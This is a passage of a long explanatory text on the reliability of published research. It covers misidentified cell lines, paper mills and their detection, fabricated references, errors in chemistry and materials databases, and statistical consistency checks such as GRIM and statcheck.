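A reader without a laboratory can search catalogues to check whether a cell line is traceable, and look up its name in the register to check whether it is known to be misidentified. Horbach and Halffman point out that data from a misidentified line can still be valid if the cells' real identity is known. For example, a reader could treat the experiments on MDA-MB-435 as research on melanoma, although the claims about breast cancer would need new tests.

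Readers can look up antibodies too if the paper gives a catalogue number, but they may learn less. A knockout test can show that an antibody attached to something other than its target without necessarily showing what. The YCharOS database also covers only about one in a thousand of the roughly 1.6 million antibodies that manufacturers sell. Ayoubi and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing antibodies against every human protein would cost about $50 million, not counting the antibodies and the knockout cells.

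A machine could do these searches for every published paper. Duchêne (2026), in *Better antibodies, better science*, warns that AI tools for summarising research do not exclude findings based on poorly tested antibodies, but does not cite a test of such tools. The fault would be fairly easy to correct for antibodies already in the database.

Looking up a name is less useful when a line has both genuine and contaminated stocks. Of the 216 misidentified lines the journal found, only 126 had no known authentic stock. For most of the other 90, a reader would probably have needed the DNA profile of the cells used in that study. The register also takes time to list misidentified lines. According to the release notes from ICLAC (2026), the committee added 15 lines with no known authentic stock between April 2024 and February 2026, and a reader who had checked any of them earlier would have found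 no warning.

Deposited data can reveal a misidentified cell line before anyone has listed it. Measurements of gene activity suggest which tissue the cells came from, as they did for MDA-MB-435. Sequencing data can help identify the line itself, because they contain the small DNA differences that distinguish one person from another, and a reader can compare these with the profiles of known lines. But these checks are possible only if researchers share their data, which the cancer biologists whose work the replication project examined had rarely done.

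If HeLa cells have contaminated one laboratory's flask and the paper includes no DNA data, it may look exactly like a paper based on the right cells. A paper based on a bad batch of antibody may look just as sound. Polyclonal antibodies vary from batch to batch because each batch comes from animal blood, so a good test result for one batch may not apply to the next. New experiments cannot always resolve the doubt. Biddle and colleagues found publications for 35 of the antibodies that had failed every test, but manufacturers had already stopped selling 16 of those 35.

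## Paper mills and fabricated articles

Paper mills sell fabricated or formulaic papers, often describing experiments that were never done. Their customers are mainly academics and doctors who need publications for their careers. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them, or written papers for others (cited in Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*).

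### How a mill makes and sells a paper

Paper mills use templates to work quickly. Many cancer papers claim that one gene makes a certain tumour grow by acting on another molecule, so a mill can write such a paper once and change the names of the gene, tumour and molecule for each new batch of customers. It invents the data or recycles old images. Richardson and colleagues traced 2,213 articles that shared images. The linked articles tended to come out at about the same time from the same publishers, as they would if mills produced them in batches.

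Paper mills sell places in the list of authors. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses. The median price was $788 for the first author's place and $420 for the fifth, and selling the first five places at median prices would bring in about $3,000. Some mills must charge much more, because one offered an editor $3,000 for each accepted paper.

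Paper mills often copy the topics they advertise from published articles, and they change the text before publication so that nobody can match a paper to its advertisement. When a business registered in Russia noticed that researchers were monitoring its website, it added 17,763 fake sales contracts to hide the 7,907 real ones.

The mill also needs journals that will accept its papers. ARDA, a business that guarantees publication, listed 14 journals on its website in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Universities often give credit only for papers in journals covered by a commercial index such as Scopus. Scopus later removed a third of the indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexed. Richardson and colleagues found that ARDA dropped journals that Scopus had removed and listed new ones in their place.

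### The mass retractions at Hindawi

The largest known case involved special issues at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi published many such issues, for which a journal asks an outside researcher, the guest editor, to gather papers on one theme and manage their review. Anyone who controls the guest editor's account can choose friendly reviewers and accept whatever a mill sends. Wiley says in *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2023) that fraudulent outside editors had subverted its processes. Some used stolen identities. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* describes a professor who edited special issues of two Hindawi journals using a former student's name and email account.

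Hindawi announced its first retractions, about 500, in September 2022. In 2023 it retracted over 8,000 articles, more than all publishers combined had in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley, Hindawi's parent company, estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million for that financial year. Wiley closed four journals that paper mills had heavily compromised, and later closed another 19. But ISSN International Centre's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* (2024) describes the later closures as part of merging Hindawi into Wiley. By then Wiley had retracted over 11,300 papers. Many of the retraction notices concern corrupted peer review, which does not prove that every paper's data were fake.

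Wiley could examine accounts and correspondence that readers never see. But Hindawi and the journal PLOS ONE name the editor who handled each paper, so outsiders can look for patterns in those names. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 PLOS ONE editors with suspicious records, 0.25% of the total. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. About 6% of the articles they handled were retracted, compared with 0.2% for other editors. Part of the gap exists because the team used retractions as one criterion for choosing the editors. The method also works only after someone has found problems in some of an editor's papers.

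When Hindawi's first retractions were announced, the publisher warned that shutting down a ring in one place can simply move it elsewhere, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). Other publishers are still finding suspect papers. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) describes a Taylor & Francis journal that retracted 119 papers in October 2026 during investigations into suspected mill activity and other problems.

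### Estimates of scale

Publishers' figures show that paper mills are a large problem, but the figures depend on how hard publishers look. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Taylor & Francis's ethics team handled 175 cases in 2019, none of them about paper mills. In 2023 it handled almost 4,000, half of them about mills. Mills were already active in 2019, so part of this increase must reflect better detection. Some publishers report that up to one in seven submissions probably comes from a mill, but they reject many submissions, so the share among published papers should be lower.

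Richardson and colleagues combined several lists into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers and counted them by year of publication. The number doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase about a hundredfold in a decade, and all scientific papers by about 60%. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection effort could produce a false trend, and that fraud may always have been common. They add that experts believe most mill papers remain undetected.

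*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by applying one test to papers from every year. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model scored each sentence for resemblance to mill writing and averaged the scores. It flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

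The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s, doubling about every five years. That is much slower than in Richardson's data. Real growth may have been faster if most of the early flags were false alarms. The model could also have missed older mill papers, because it was trained mainly on papers published after 2012.

### Why a flagged share is not a fraud rate

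Scancar and colleagues tested the model on two sets of papers not used to train it. It caught 87% of the mill papers in both sets, and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in one and 1% in the other. Because genuine papers greatly outnumber fake ones, the model could wrongly flag many papers even at these rates.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers come from mills, and that the model catches 87 of them but also flags 36 (4%) of the 900 genuine papers. Then 29% of the flagged papers are genuine, which matches Scancar and colleagues' estimate of about 30%. But the model would then flag 12.3% of the literature, and it flagged only 9.87%. The table works backwards from the 9.87%, assuming that the model catches 87% of mill papers.

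| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Implied share of papers from mills | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | 9% |
| 4% | 7.1% | 38% |
| 7% | 3.6% | 68% |
| 9.87% | 0% | 100% |

The answer therefore depends on how often the model flags ordinary genuine papers, and the tests did not measure this well. Scancar and colleagues wanted controls that were very unlikely to be fake, so they chose papers mostly from four leading journals and from Scandinavian, Finnish and Taiwanese institutions. A routine but genuine study from a provincial Chinese hospital may resemble a mill paper much more closely than an article in *Cell* does.

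The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. The tests included so few Chinese controls that they could hardly have revealed a tendency to flag genuine Chinese work. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers the model missed were Chinese, which suggests that it does not flag Chinese papers automatically, but most of the mill papers in the tests were Chinese anyway.

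The model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported a paper mill, which is some evidence that its false alarm rate is low. The true share of paper-mill articles in cancer research could exceed 10% if many mills use templates that the model never learned. An earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole was 3%. A figure of several per cent for cancer research seems well supported, but a more precise one does not. Scancar and colleagues say that a person should look more closely at a flagged paper, and that a flag does not establish misconduct.

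### Signs of a mill paper, and what AI does to them

Some signs are visible in a single paper. Mills and plagiarists have used software that replaces words with synonyms so that copied text escapes plagiarism checks. The software also replaces technical terms, producing "tortured phrases" such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer. Gene research papers often print the short DNA or RNA sequences supposedly used to detect or switch off a gene, and readers can look these up in a public database. In some papers the sequence matches a different gene or none at all, so the experiment could not have worked as described. Such errors can also point to a mill, though honest authors make them too. GIJN reports that Jennifer Byrne's team screened 12,000 cancer papers and found errors that could indicate mill involvement in nearly 6%.

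Scancar's model did not use the sequences or cell lines, but it flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found errors in them. This is some independent evidence that the wording and the errors have a common source.

Other signs appear only across many papers. Customers who buy places on the same paper may have no previous connection and may work in different countries and fields. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) looked for researchers with publishing records like this and compared them with a database of papers containing tortured phrases. Only 16% of the researchers had written a paper in the database, but 72% had either done so or had a co-author who had. Having such a co-author is weak evidence against any one person, though, because an honest scientist with many collaborators may well have a dishonest one.

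Screening for phrases can catch a mill's first paper, while network methods work only after its customers have published several. But generative AI makes phrase screening less useful. A language model can reword a copied article fluently and write each paper differently, which removes both tortured phrases and repeated templates. The network study found that the share of suspect papers with tortured phrases had already fallen in 2022. The number of cancer papers that Scancar's model flagged also stopped rising after 2022. Mills may have switched to AI, but publishers may also have improved their checks, or the database may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

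AI makes it easier to fake other records too. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network that used language models to rephrase genuine research and posted the results as preprints, apparently to raise citation counts. Links between authors should remain useful for detecting fabricated papers for longer than wording, because better writing tools don't hide who bought places on which papers.

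### Formulaic papers from public health data

Paper mills can download real data instead of inventing it. NHANES, a US government health survey, offers anyone free data on thousands of variables, including participants' diets, chemicals in their blood and their diseases. An author can pick one exposure and one disease, run a standard analysis and fill in a template. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists reports on the misuse of open data and on AI flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research.

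Suppose a mill tests 100 exposures against 50 diseases. This gives 5,000 possible papers, and at a 5% significance threshold, about 250 of them would report an association by chance even if no exposure affected any disease. The mill would only need to write those 250. Each paper would contain real data and a correct calculation, so it would pass a reproducibility check and show no sign of fabrication.

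Readers can check these papers more thoroughly than most others because they have access to the same data the papers used. They can set a stricter significance threshold that allows for the number of possible tests (here 0.05 divided by 5,000, or 0.00001), add omitted control variables, or check whether the association appears in survey years the paper did not use.

### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used an automated system to check the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one work that did not exist. The rate was one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025. It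 was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

A paper with a fabricated reference did not necessarily come from a mill, and its data may be real. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 91% contained only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool had written. In one paper, however, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

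Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, said the audit gave too little detail about its methods, which relied on AI. The audit may also have missed many fabrications. The sample contained 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology, but the team could verify only 97.1 million of them. Invented works are probably more common among references that are hard to trace.

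Anyone with access to a library catalogue can detect this kind of error, and publishers could automate the check. The integrity researcher Mohammad Hosseini considers these errors a smaller problem than AI-generated citations of real papers that do not support the claim. A reader has to read and understand the cited paper to find those.

### Are mill papers easy to ignore?

Mill papers would do little harm to a careful reader if most of them went unread in obscure journals. Some are easy to dismiss. One journal that ARDA listed, supposedly about HIV/AIDS care, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

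Some mill papers appear in prominent journals and attract attention. In 2022 Scancar's model flagged nearly 12% of the cancer papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, a July 2026 item in *Nature*'s newsletter, reports that likely mill papers in molecular oncology had twice as many citations as genuine ones. Suspected mill papers often cite each other, so the citation counts exaggerate their influence on honest researchers.

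The influence of paper mill articles extends beyond other mill papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", an invented institution used as a front for selling authorship. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

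Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, are especially vulnerable to fabricated articles because leaving out a study without good reason would also introduce bias. A review might include ten studies of 100 people each, on a treatment that does nothing. Eight are genuine and find an average effect of zero, while two are fabricated and report a d of 0.8. A simple average gives an effect of 0.16 with a p-value of about 0.01. With methods that allow for disagreement between studies, the result would probably not be significant, but the estimate would still be 0.16. The usual checks of study quality offer little protection because they mostly assess a study's methods as the paper describes them.

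Retractions help only if journals issue them and readers notice. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace, and the team expects only about a quarter of all such papers ever to be retracted. When Topaz's team checked, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Other papers may also keep citing work after it is retracted. *Quantifying structural vulnerabilities and resilience to research integrity risks*, a study of ten biomedical fields, treats this as a risk to the research that builds on that work.

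Paper mills mislead readers more on some questions than on others. Richardson and colleagues compared closely related areas of RNA biology and found that journals had retracted only about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but at the peak about 4% of those on cancer and microRNAs, short molecules that help control genes. The rate of published corrections was similar in all the areas, so a difference in scrutiny probably does not explain the gap. Scancar's model flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer but less than 2% of those on population studies or care for the dying.

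Paper-mill articles can make up a much larger share of the research on a single gene than of the literature as a whole. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a mill can insert the name of any of them into a template. Little-studied genes are convenient because few reviewers know enough about them to object and few earlier results contradict the invented ones. Three mill papers would hardly affect a reader's view of a gene with thousands of genuine studies, but they could be most of the research on an obscure one.

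Paper mills can greatly reduce how much a reader can conclude from a positive paper. In the earlier example, one positive paper raised the probability that an idea was true from 10% to 47%. If half of the studies on the question came from mills, which report support whether or not the idea is true, one positive paper would raise it only to 15%. A reader who finds only a few similar papers on an obscure gene may do best to treat the gene as almost unstudied.

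## Chemistry and materials data taken from the literature

Chemists and materials scientists often take numbers from the literature, such as how much product a reaction gives, how strongly a drug acts on a protein, or where the atoms sit in a crystal. They collect these numbers in databases and train models on them. Even if every paper is honest, such a database can be misleading, because chemists rarely publish their failures and because values can change between the paper and the database.

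### What published reactions can teach a model

The Suzuki coupling is a standard way to join two molecules, one carrying a halogen, such as bromine, and the other carrying boron. A palladium catalyst helps bond the carbon atom that held the bromine to the carbon atom that held the boron. Chemists often use the reaction to build drugs from ring-shaped pieces. They have to choose a base, a solvent and a temperature, and conditions that suit one pair of pieces may work badly for another. They measure success by the yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the most the reaction could have produced.

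Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, tested whether models could learn the best reaction conditions from published examples. They took 16,748 couplings from Reaxys, a database of reactions, and sorted the bases into seven classes and the solvents into six. They trained several models of their own and tested three that other groups had developed. For comparison, they used a rule that always picks the most popular conditions.

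The first two columns of figures below show how often each method named the base and solvent the chemists had used. The last column covers 316 cases in which chemists had joined the same two molecules under two sets of conditions and got clearly different yields. It shows how often each method picked the conditions with the higher yield.

| Method | First guess matches | One of three guesses matches | Picks the better conditions |
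|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular conditions | 25% | 59% | 44% |
| Reaction Conditions Recommender | 39% | 51% | 35% |
| Rel-GAT | 40% | 63% | 47% |
| Yield-BERT | 13% | 15% | 51% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not do significantly better than the popularity rule. That is a little harsh, since two of the three beat it on the first guess, although one of those two had already seen these reactions in training. But a model that matches the published conditions has only predicted what chemists chose. The last column shows how well the models told better conditions from worse ones. A coin toss would score 50%, and no model did noticeably better. The popularity rule did slightly worse than a coin toss, perhaps because chemists are more likely to publish a second set of conditions when it improves on the usual one.

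The models also predicted yields poorly. The average published yield was 77%, and predicting 77% for every reaction gave an average error of 16.3 percentage points. The best of the team's own models had an average error of 15.6 points. These models typically predicted that yields under the best and worst conditions would differ by 5 to 10 points, whereas in experiments they differ by about 20 to 30.

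### Habits and missing failures

An average yield of 77% suggests that many poor results were never published. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* finds that published yields for another common coupling reaction also skew high. This form of publication bias can arise without anyone hiding results, because a chemist who gets a poor yield may adjust the reaction until it works and then publish the version that worked.

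Chemists also tend to copy conditions from earlier papers or use whatever is already in the laboratory. Suppose conditions A work for 80% of molecule pairs and conditions B for only 40%, but chemists are used to B, so they try it 1,000 times and A 100 times. If they publish only the successes, the literature will contain 400 reactions using B and 80 using A. A reader would see five times as many reactions using B and have no way to learn that B fails more often.

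Comparing reactions of the same two molecules would avoid this problem, but few chemists repeat a successful reaction under conditions that will probably be worse. Only 511 of the 16,748 couplings, about 3%, involved the same molecules as another coupling but a different class of base or solvent. Beker's team also tried a statistical correction that treats unreported conditions as untested instead of unsuitable, but it did not improve the predictions.

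Yield-BERT's results suggest that the data were at least part of the problem. Its developers trained it on 5,760 Suzuki couplings that varied the starting materials and conditions but all made the same product, and its average error was 8.1 points. When Beker and colleagues retrained it on the published reactions, the error rose to about 14 points. But the published reactions were also far more diverse, which would make them harder to predict even if the literature recorded every failure.

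Later in 2022, three of the same chemists, Nicholas Angello, Martin Burke and Bartosz Grzybowski, took part in a project that ran new experiments. According to ChemistryViews' *Conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura Coupling Optimized with Machine Learning*, the team first narrowed the enormous number of possible combinations. A robot then ran reactions, a model learned from the results, and the model chose the next reactions to reduce its uncertainty. Such a loop records low yields as well as high ones and tests the same molecules under several conditions.

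The team found conditions that doubled the average yield compared with a widely used standard. University of Illinois' *Artificial intelligence and molecule machine join forces to generalize automated chemistry* (2022) reports that the work took two months and that the conditions also did well on combinations of molecules the model had not trained on. The two projects had slightly different tasks, since the first looked for the best conditions for each pair of molecules and the second for one set that works well across many pairs. Still, the result shows that much better conditions existed than the ones chemists had settled on. A reader could have suspected this from the lack of comparisons in the literature, but finding the better conditions took new experiments.

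### Crystal structures that break the rules of chemistry

Theory can sometimes expose an error without a new experiment, as it has in many databases of metal-organic frameworks. These are crystals in which carbon-based molecules called linkers connect metal atoms into a scaffold full of tiny pores. Chemists have made tens of thousands of frameworks and hope to use some of them to capture carbon dioxide or store gases. They cannot test every one, so they use each framework's published crystal structure to simulate how much gas it would hold.

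Most published structures need preparation before use. X-rays barely detect hydrogen atoms, so they may be missing or in the wrong place. When an atom can occupy either of two positions, the published structure may include both. The pores often still contain solvent from the synthesis. Software adds hydrogens, chooses between positions and removes solvent, and it can make mistakes at each step. According to *LitMOF* (2025), recent analyses show that nearly half of the entries in framework databases contain substantial errors. In *MOFChecker*, Jin, Jablonka and colleagues (2025) found significant errors in 38% of the structures in one established database.

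Many of these errors show up in the metals' oxidation states. An oxidation state is, roughly, the number of electrons an atom has given up. In a neutral crystal, the positive charges of the metals must balance the negative charges of everything else. *MOSAEC-DB* (Gibaldi, Kapeliukha and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that works out the charge of each linker from its structure, then calculates the oxidation states the metals would need. The program flags the structure if any metal would need a state that is impossible or very rare.

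In a framework with one linker of charge −2 and one neutral water molecule per magnesium atom, the magnesium must be +2, its normal state. If the water's two hydrogen atoms are missing from the file, the program counts the remaining oxygen atom as −2, and the magnesium would have to be +4 to balance the charges. But a magnesium atom has only two outer electrons to lose, so we can tell that the structure is wrong without examining the crystal.

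The check misses errors that leave a metal in a plausible oxidation state. Some frameworks are charged, and loose ions in their pores balance the charge. Suppose a framework contains copper in the +2 state, and software removes a negative ion along with the solvent. The charges would still balance if the copper were +1, which is also common, so the structure passes. Gibaldi and colleagues tested the program on about 16,000 structures that people had checked by hand. It was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a structure, but only about 85% when it cleared one.

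Jin and colleagues' program can catch some of the errors that this method misses. It estimates each metal's oxidation state from the atoms around it, using a model trained on many known structures, and then adds up all the charges. If it estimates that the copper is +2, the total is +1 instead of zero, so an ion with a charge of −1 may be missing. The program can then compare the structure with the chemical formula in the original database entry, which may still include the lost ion. It typically repairs about half of the faulty structures. *LitMOF* describes a system of language-model agents that also consults the original papers. That system repaired 9,277 structures, 69% of the invalid entries it targeted.

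The errors matter because screening studies rank thousands of frameworks and recommend the best for synthesis. Chung and Lah (2026), in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, report that White and colleagues re-examined the top candidates from eight recent screening studies and found that 52% were chemically invalid. A missing ion can make a framework look better than it is by leaving more room in the pores. Researchers also usually assume the damaged structure is neutral, which changes the charges they assign to the remaining atoms and so how strongly the framework seems to attract a gas. In a test case on capturing carbon dioxide from air, *LitMOF* found that structural errors promoted bad candidates and hid good ones.

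The 52% is close to the error rate in the databases as a whole, so the rankings may not have favoured invalid structures by much, though the comparison is rough because error rates differ between databases. Errors can also spread to hypothetical frameworks, which researchers assemble on a computer from pieces of known ones. A faulty piece can end up in many of them. Chung and Lah warn that models trained on such structures may treat impossible chemistry as normal.

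### Errors in copying

A copying error puts a wrong value in the database even though the paper is correct. A reader can in principle always find the error by checking the source, but this is slow when a database holds millions of values.

*RUBY* (2026), a technical report from the drug-discovery company Genesis Molecular AI, describes an audit of data on drug potency, a measure of how little of a compound it takes to affect a protein. The company gathered 5.90 million data points from public sources, including the databases ChEMBL and BindingDB, and checked as many as it could against the original documents. It removed or withheld 8.4% of the data, and another 41.9% passed.

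The overall error rate could be higher or lower than 8.4%. About half of the data neither passed nor was removed, and the company could audit only records whose sources were openly available. Of the data it either passed or removed, it removed about one in six. Passing was also a fairly weak test, because for 68% of the data that passed, the company had used only an abstract or a supplement. On the other hand, it checked at most 15 compounds per document in detail, so some of the values it removed may have been correct.

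In one case, a patent reported how strongly 885 compounds inhibited FLAP, a protein that helps the body produce inflammatory molecules. Both databases had assigned the results to flap endonuclease 1, an unrelated enzyme that cuts loose flaps of DNA. A model trained on these data would learn to associate the structures of anti-inflammatory compounds with blocking a DNA-cutting enzyme. Checking the data against physical laws would not reveal the mistake, since the compounds and the numbers were real, and 885 similar results support each other. Comparing the two databases would not help either, because databases share records, so their agreement may be no more independent than that of two papers on the same contaminated cells.

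In another patent, 10 of the 15 records that the company sampled gave the structure of an intermediate from the synthesis instead of the compound that the chemists had tested.

Language models can now extract data from papers on a large scale, but they make copying errors too. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to collect measurements of electro-optic crystals. Applying a voltage to these crystals changes how they bend light, and engineers use them to encode electrical signals in light. The model extracted 816 values from 43 papers, and 414 passed automatic checks. Manoj and colleagues compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a hand-compiled set and found that 30 (27%) were defective.

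Simple checks that needed no reference data caught 21 of the 30. Most of these checks relied on symmetry. A crystal's electro-optic response depends on the directions of the voltage and the light, so describing it fully takes up to 18 numbers. The crystal's symmetry forces some of these to be zero and others to be equal. In barium titanate at room temperature, for example, only five of the 18 can differ from zero. If a database lists a large value for one of the other 13, either the number or its label must be wrong.

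In an earlier run, nearly half of the values counted as wrong were correct numbers under the wrong label. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, and other projects report much lower error rates. *ORCHID* (2026), which collects thermodynamic data on materials, found wrong values or states in 3 of the 110 literature values it audited. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

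Ambiguous reporting in the paper itself may also cause the mistake. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (Cheng, 2026) shows how it can create a 100-fold error in the conductivity of solid electrolytes, which carry ions in some kinds of battery, when values pass between papers and databases.

### Why a search for the best material finds errors

A small share of wrong values may do little harm to an average, but it can ruin a search for the highest value. Suppose a database lists 1,000 materials, and the true values of some useful property centre on 10, with about two-thirds of them between 5 and 20. Misplaced decimal points make 25 of the recorded values ten times too large and another 25 ten times too small. If the true values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 18 of the 20 largest values in the database will be errors. Although 95%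 of the recorded values are correct, someone who orders the top 20 materials for testing will waste most of the money.

Picking materials with the highest reported values favours upward errors, much as picking significant results exaggerates effects in small studies. Downward errors cause a loss that is harder to notice, because an excellent material whose reported value is ten times too small will never appear near the top of the list.

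Manoj and colleagues measured the problem in a simulated dataset, where they knew which values were wrong. Before cleaning, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors. They then checked the values in several ways, including against physical laws, other papers, and a model's predictions. Together these checks caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong. A model trained on the cleaned data came within about 3% of the accuracy of one trained on perfect data. The simulation contained only the kinds of error that the researchers chose to include, so the checks might do worse on a real database.

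Discarding every extreme value would risk removing real discoveries. Manoj and colleagues point out that an unusually good material has often appeared in only one paper, so there may be no second measurement to compare it with. Checking values against physical limits is safer because those limits do not depend on the values reported for other materials. For instance, the amount of charge that a battery material can store cannot exceed a limit set by its chemical formula and the number of electrons that take part in the reaction. A reported value above that limit is wrong and can be discarded without also removing surprising values below it that might be real.

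### Missing measurement conditions

Two correct measurements of the same material can disagree because the conditions were different. An electro-optic crystal responds differently to a voltage depending on whether it is free to change shape or held in place. A superscript marks the difference, but papers often omit it. The measured value also depends on temperature, the wavelength of the light, and whether the sample is a thin film or a bulk crystal. Manoj and colleagues found that many of their records lacked the conditions needed to tell them apart. They expect these missing conditions to become the main limit on databases built from the literature once wrong numbers are under control.

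A model given two different values for what looks like the same measurement can only treat the difference as noise. If it predicts the average, that value may not be right for either experiment. Drug data have the same problem, because some measures of potency depend on how the laboratory set up the test, and results from living cells also depend on how easily the compound enters the cells.

Leaving out a condition can also turn a true statement into a false record. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) gives examples involving superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. A single layer of iron selenide on a particular base was reported to become superconducting at 109 K. The database recorded this temperature for ordinary solid iron selenide, which becomes superconducting near 8 K. An automatic check that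 the paper contained both the number and the material's name would have passed this record. The database also listed compounds of hydrogen with lanthanum and yttrium at 288 K and 276 K, temperatures that researchers had calculated but not measured.

Someone who returned to those papers could correct the records, but careful reading cannot recover a condition that was never reported. About 20% of the Suzuki records in Beker's study gave no temperature, and some of those temperatures may also be missing from the original papers, like the missing details in the cancer biology papers.

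### Errors in the original measurement

If the original measurement was wrong, checking the database against the paper won't reveal the error, because the two values match. A reader can still notice when a value doesn't fit with what else is known about chemistry. Pentane, hexane, heptane and octane are chains of five, six, seven and eight carbon atoms, and they boil at about 36, 69, 98 and 126 °C. If a database listed heptane at 89 °C, a reader could spot the mistake from the uneven gaps between its boiling point and those of hexane and octane.

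Models can learn more complicated versions of this pattern. In *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, Qu, Kearsley and colleagues trained a model on published measurements of organic compounds. A recorded boiling point far from such a model's prediction would be worth checking. In an earlier project, chemists used neural networks to compare data on the chemical elements in different handbooks. They found discrepancies of 10% to 900% and used the networks to judge which values were probably correct. They tested the method by checking its results for boiling points and heats of vaporisation against the original literature.

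*Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) used the same idea on a database of about 17,000 molecules, too many to check by hand. The researchers examined some of the molecules whose recorded solubility in water was furthest from their models' predictions. One molecule had broken down, and the recorded value was the solubility of its breakdown product. For another, the literature contained two values that differed more than 1,000-fold. The database used the higher one, but the model's prediction was closer to the lower.

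This method works best for isolated mistakes. A model trained on the 885 misassigned FLAP results would probably reproduce the same errors, so none of those results would stand out. A large disagreement can also mean that the model is wrong about an unusual molecule. For the molecule with two published solubilities, the prediction is a good reason to doubt the higher value, but it would take a new measurement to be sure.

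## Tests that find errors and fraud in reported numbers and images

A chemist can check a reported boiling point against those of similar molecules, but few results in psychology or medicine follow such exact patterns. Researchers who check papers in those fields mostly test whether the numbers in a paper could all be true at once. Some of these tests need only one sentence of the paper, while others need the full dataset.

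### Checking the arithmetic

The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs only an average and the number of answers it was calculated from. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 3.48. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.48 is impossible.

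The test works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits can occur, so it would catch about 80% of averages typed at random. With 50 answers it would catch half, and with 100 or more it would catch none.

*The GRIM Test* describes a trial on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Of the 71 articles with averages that the researchers could test, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. The researchers asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. Three of the nine articles needed extensive corrections. The test can give false alarms when a paper doesn't mention missing answers. For example, an average of 3.47 is impossible for 20 people but possible if one of them skipped the question.

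Statcheck, a free program, recalculates p-values from the other numbers reported with them. A psychology paper might report "t(40) = 1.90, p = 0.03". The first two numbers, which reflect the amount of data and the size of the difference relative to its uncertainty, determine the third. In this example p should be 0.065, so the result is not significant. The program's developers and their colleagues ran it on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers that used such tests contained at least one p-value that did not match its other numbers. In one paper in eight, the mismatch may have changed whether a result was significant. *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, an earlier check of 281 articles, found errors in around 18% of results, with more errors in low-impact journals.

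Some of these mismatches are not mistakes, because researchers sometimes run a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted and halves the p-value. In the example this gives 0.032, so the reported 0.03 would be right if the researchers had used a one-sided test and forgotten to mention it. The program can also read only results written in psychology's standard format, and it found usable results in little more than half of the articles.

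### Duplicated and altered images

In biology a picture is often the main evidence. Two separate experiments never produce exactly the same specks and smudges, so if one photograph appears under two different labels, at least one label is wrong. Someone may have pasted the same file twice by accident. The duplication is harder to explain as an accident when the second copy is rotated or mirrored, or when part of a picture is repeated within the same picture, as happens if someone copies a band on a western blot to invent a result.

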